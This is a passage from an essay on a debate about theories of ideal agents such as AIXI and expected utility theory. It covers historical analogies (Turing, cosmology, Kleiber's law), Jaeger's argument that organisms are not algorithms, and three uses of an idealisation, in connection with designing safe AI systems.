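Altair replied that he had not meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality. He constantly worries whether his assumptions are realistic, and he will look for ways to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. After more than three years, he doesn't yet have such a theory and may need several more. When another commenter compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test, he answered that he wants testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

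This concedes much of the anonymous commenter's point, and the remaining disagreement is mainly about timing. It is also hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. If the finished theory will cover today's systems, studying them now could expose bad assumptions early.

Wyeth gave an example in the same discussion. He had expected language models to be reasonably good at the kind of prediction AIXI makes, even without special training, and he reported that they apparently are. He called the evidence very loose, but the example shows that an ideal model that nobody can run may still suggest an experiment.

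Ngo also commented on the essay, saying that he now holds a view very close to the realism he once criticised. He thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. But the theory he is developing describes an agent as a coalition of cooperating parts rather than a single set of beliefs and goals. So someone can expect a neat theory of agents and still doubt that expected utility theory is the right one.

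### What the historical examples show

Altair wrote that Turing developed computability theory so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One remembered from a biography that Turing's 1936 paper answered David Hilbert's question, in pure mathematics, about whether a mechanical procedure could settle every mathematical statement. Altair said he wasn't very confident in his version.

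At the time, a "computer" was usually a person who did sums, and Turing analysed what such a person can do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. He needed no experiments because examples were all around him, which supports Altair. But mathematicians also had strong evidence that Turing had found the right concept, because Alonzo Church and others had defined computation in very different ways and all the definitions covered the same functions. Theorists of ideal agents have not converged like this, and they still disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem. The anonymous commenter suggested that computation may simply be unusually easy to formalise.

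Another commenter thought the study of agents might be more like the study of complex systems, citing Kleiber's law as an example. An animal's energy use rises roughly with the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists measured this pattern decades before anyone derived it from the way blood vessels branch. Without the measurements, theorists would not have known there was a pattern to explain.

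Altair's other examples are cosmology and nuclear physics. Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe, but they can observe it. In the 1960s, radio astronomers detected faint radiation left over from a hot early universe, which persuaded most cosmologists to give up the rival theory that the universe has always looked much the same. Physicists achieved the first nuclear chain reaction on their first attempt, but only after measuring how neutrons behaved in many smaller piles that could not sustain one. Both cases show that theory can succeed where a full trial is impossible or dangerous, but in both the theorists relied heavily on the evidence they could get.

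A list of such successes is weak evidence on its own, because people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Twenty famous examples could have come from 40 attempts or from 40,000. One defender of theory replied that most experiments are forgettable too, and that ideas like Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments have been valuable enough to make up for many failures. This is a fair argument against dismissing theoretical work for a low success rate. But as the anonymous commenter pointed out, scientists came to trust these ideas about nature after checking them against observations.

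Astronomers who assumed that planetary orbits had a simple shape made more progress than they would have by expecting no rule at all. The circular model was useful because the data were good enough to show that it was wrong. Kepler gave up circles because his best circular model of Mars disagreed with the recorded positions by about a quarter of the Moon's width.

### Organisms that are not programs

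Both sides of this argument mostly assume that a program could at least model a mind. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that living agents are not algorithms. A cell makes its own parts, since its enzymes help build the molecules that make more enzymes, and its most basic goal is to keep this process going. An algorithm's goals come from the people who write or train it. Computer designers keep software separate from hardware so one program can run on many machines, but the two are inseparable in a cell because its genes code for the enzymes that read them.

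Jaeger's last difference between algorithms and organisms uses a distinction from Savage's work on decision theory. An algorithm exists in a "small world", where every problem is well defined, while an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading. The organism has to work out which problems matter before it can solve any, as even a bacterium does when it distinguishes food from poison.

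Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate processes that produce themselves, but he cites arguments by the biologist Robert Rosen and others that any such simulation must be incomplete. He also denies that a process is a computation just because a computer can approximate it. In his view, Turing described how a person calculates by rote, and people are mistaken to treat this as a theory of all physical processes or of thought.

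Computationalists, who hold that thinking is a kind of computation, can answer that a model need not share the nature of what it describes. Newton's equations predict where planets will go, even though planets don't solve them. Likewise, an agent program can match an organism's actions even if the organism contains no such program. Whether the program then really chooses is a harder question. Some processes, such as addition, really happen when a computer simulates them, while others, such as storms, don't. McCarthy treated choosing as more like addition, while Jaeger treats it as more like a storm.

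Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a related argument that machines can never match general human intelligence because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. The same reply works against the parts of Jaeger's case that depend on present computers and materials, but not against Rosen's argument, which is about any algorithm.

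Jaeger also says that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous problems. Language models now act sensibly on many vague requests, which is evidence against this claim unless every such success is mere mimicry. In that case, the claim isn't about behaviour, so no behavioural test could support or refute it.

The distinction between small and large worlds is the most serious part of the objection for theories of ideal agents. Savage thought it preposterous to plan one's entire life as a single decision, and he meant his theory for problems small enough to lay out in full. Economists who test GARP define the problem for people by giving them a list of goods and prices. AIXI doesn't need the problem narrowed in this way, but only because it has unlimited computing power. None of the theorems about ideal agents explains how a finite agent decides what is worth considering.

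### Three uses of an idealisation

These disputes last partly because people want different things from an ideal. A block sliding down a frictionless plane that slopes at 30 degrees accelerates at 4.9 metres per second per second. No such plane exists, but physicists and engineers can still use it as an approximation, a standard or a design.

To use the frictionless plane as an approximation, a physicist adds a correction for friction. With a typical friction coefficient of 0.2, the acceleration falls to 3.2, and the correction shrinks as the plane gets smoother. The philosopher Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) calls this Galilean idealisation, in which theorists distort a system to make it easier to analyse and expect to remove the distortions later. To use the plane as a standard, an engineer compares a real slope with it and finds that friction wastes about 35% of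 the energy. A rougher slope would waste more, but the standard would not be wrong. To use the plane as a design, the engineer floats the block on a cushion of air, which makes the frictionless equation almost true.

An approximation is useful only if the corrections work. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that fundamental laws are strictly true only of the objects in theorists' models. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she discussed a banknote blowing around a city square. No physicist has a model that predicts where it will land, and she saw no good reason to assume that mechanics covers it anyway. Most physicists would reply that mechanics does cover it, but the calculation is too difficult. A household's daily shopping looks more like the banknote, while people's choices between simple gambles look more like the sliding block, since one correction,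 extra weight for certainty, explains a common departure from expected utility.

The anonymous commenter wants the theory to approximate real minds, and so asks what it predicts about people and language models. Altair mainly wants a design for building powerful AI systems that are safe, and hopes the right theorems will help provide one. A language model that fits the theory badly doesn't refute such a design. But a design is useful only if someone can build it, and developers train AI systems rather than write their decision rules by hand. This is why Shah asked how many layers separate the theory from the finished system.

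Kosoy is also thinking of design when she says that the question is which goals to give a powerful agent, not how to describe the goals people have. When she compares her theory to complexity theory, she is looking for a standard for what any agent could achieve. Ngo's original complaint was about approximation. He doubted that we can learn much about the AI systems people will actually build by studying the limit of perfect rationality. Jaeger can be right about organisms without affecting Altair's project, because an engineer who designs an agent intends to supply its goals from outside.

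People misunderstand each other most when they treat an argument for one use of a theory as an argument for another. If inconsistent agents lose money to anyone who exploits them, that is a reason to adopt consistency as a standard, but it doesn't show that powerful AI systems will be consistent. To support that prediction, theorists would need evidence that training or competition removes inconsistencies in the kinds of choice they want to predict.
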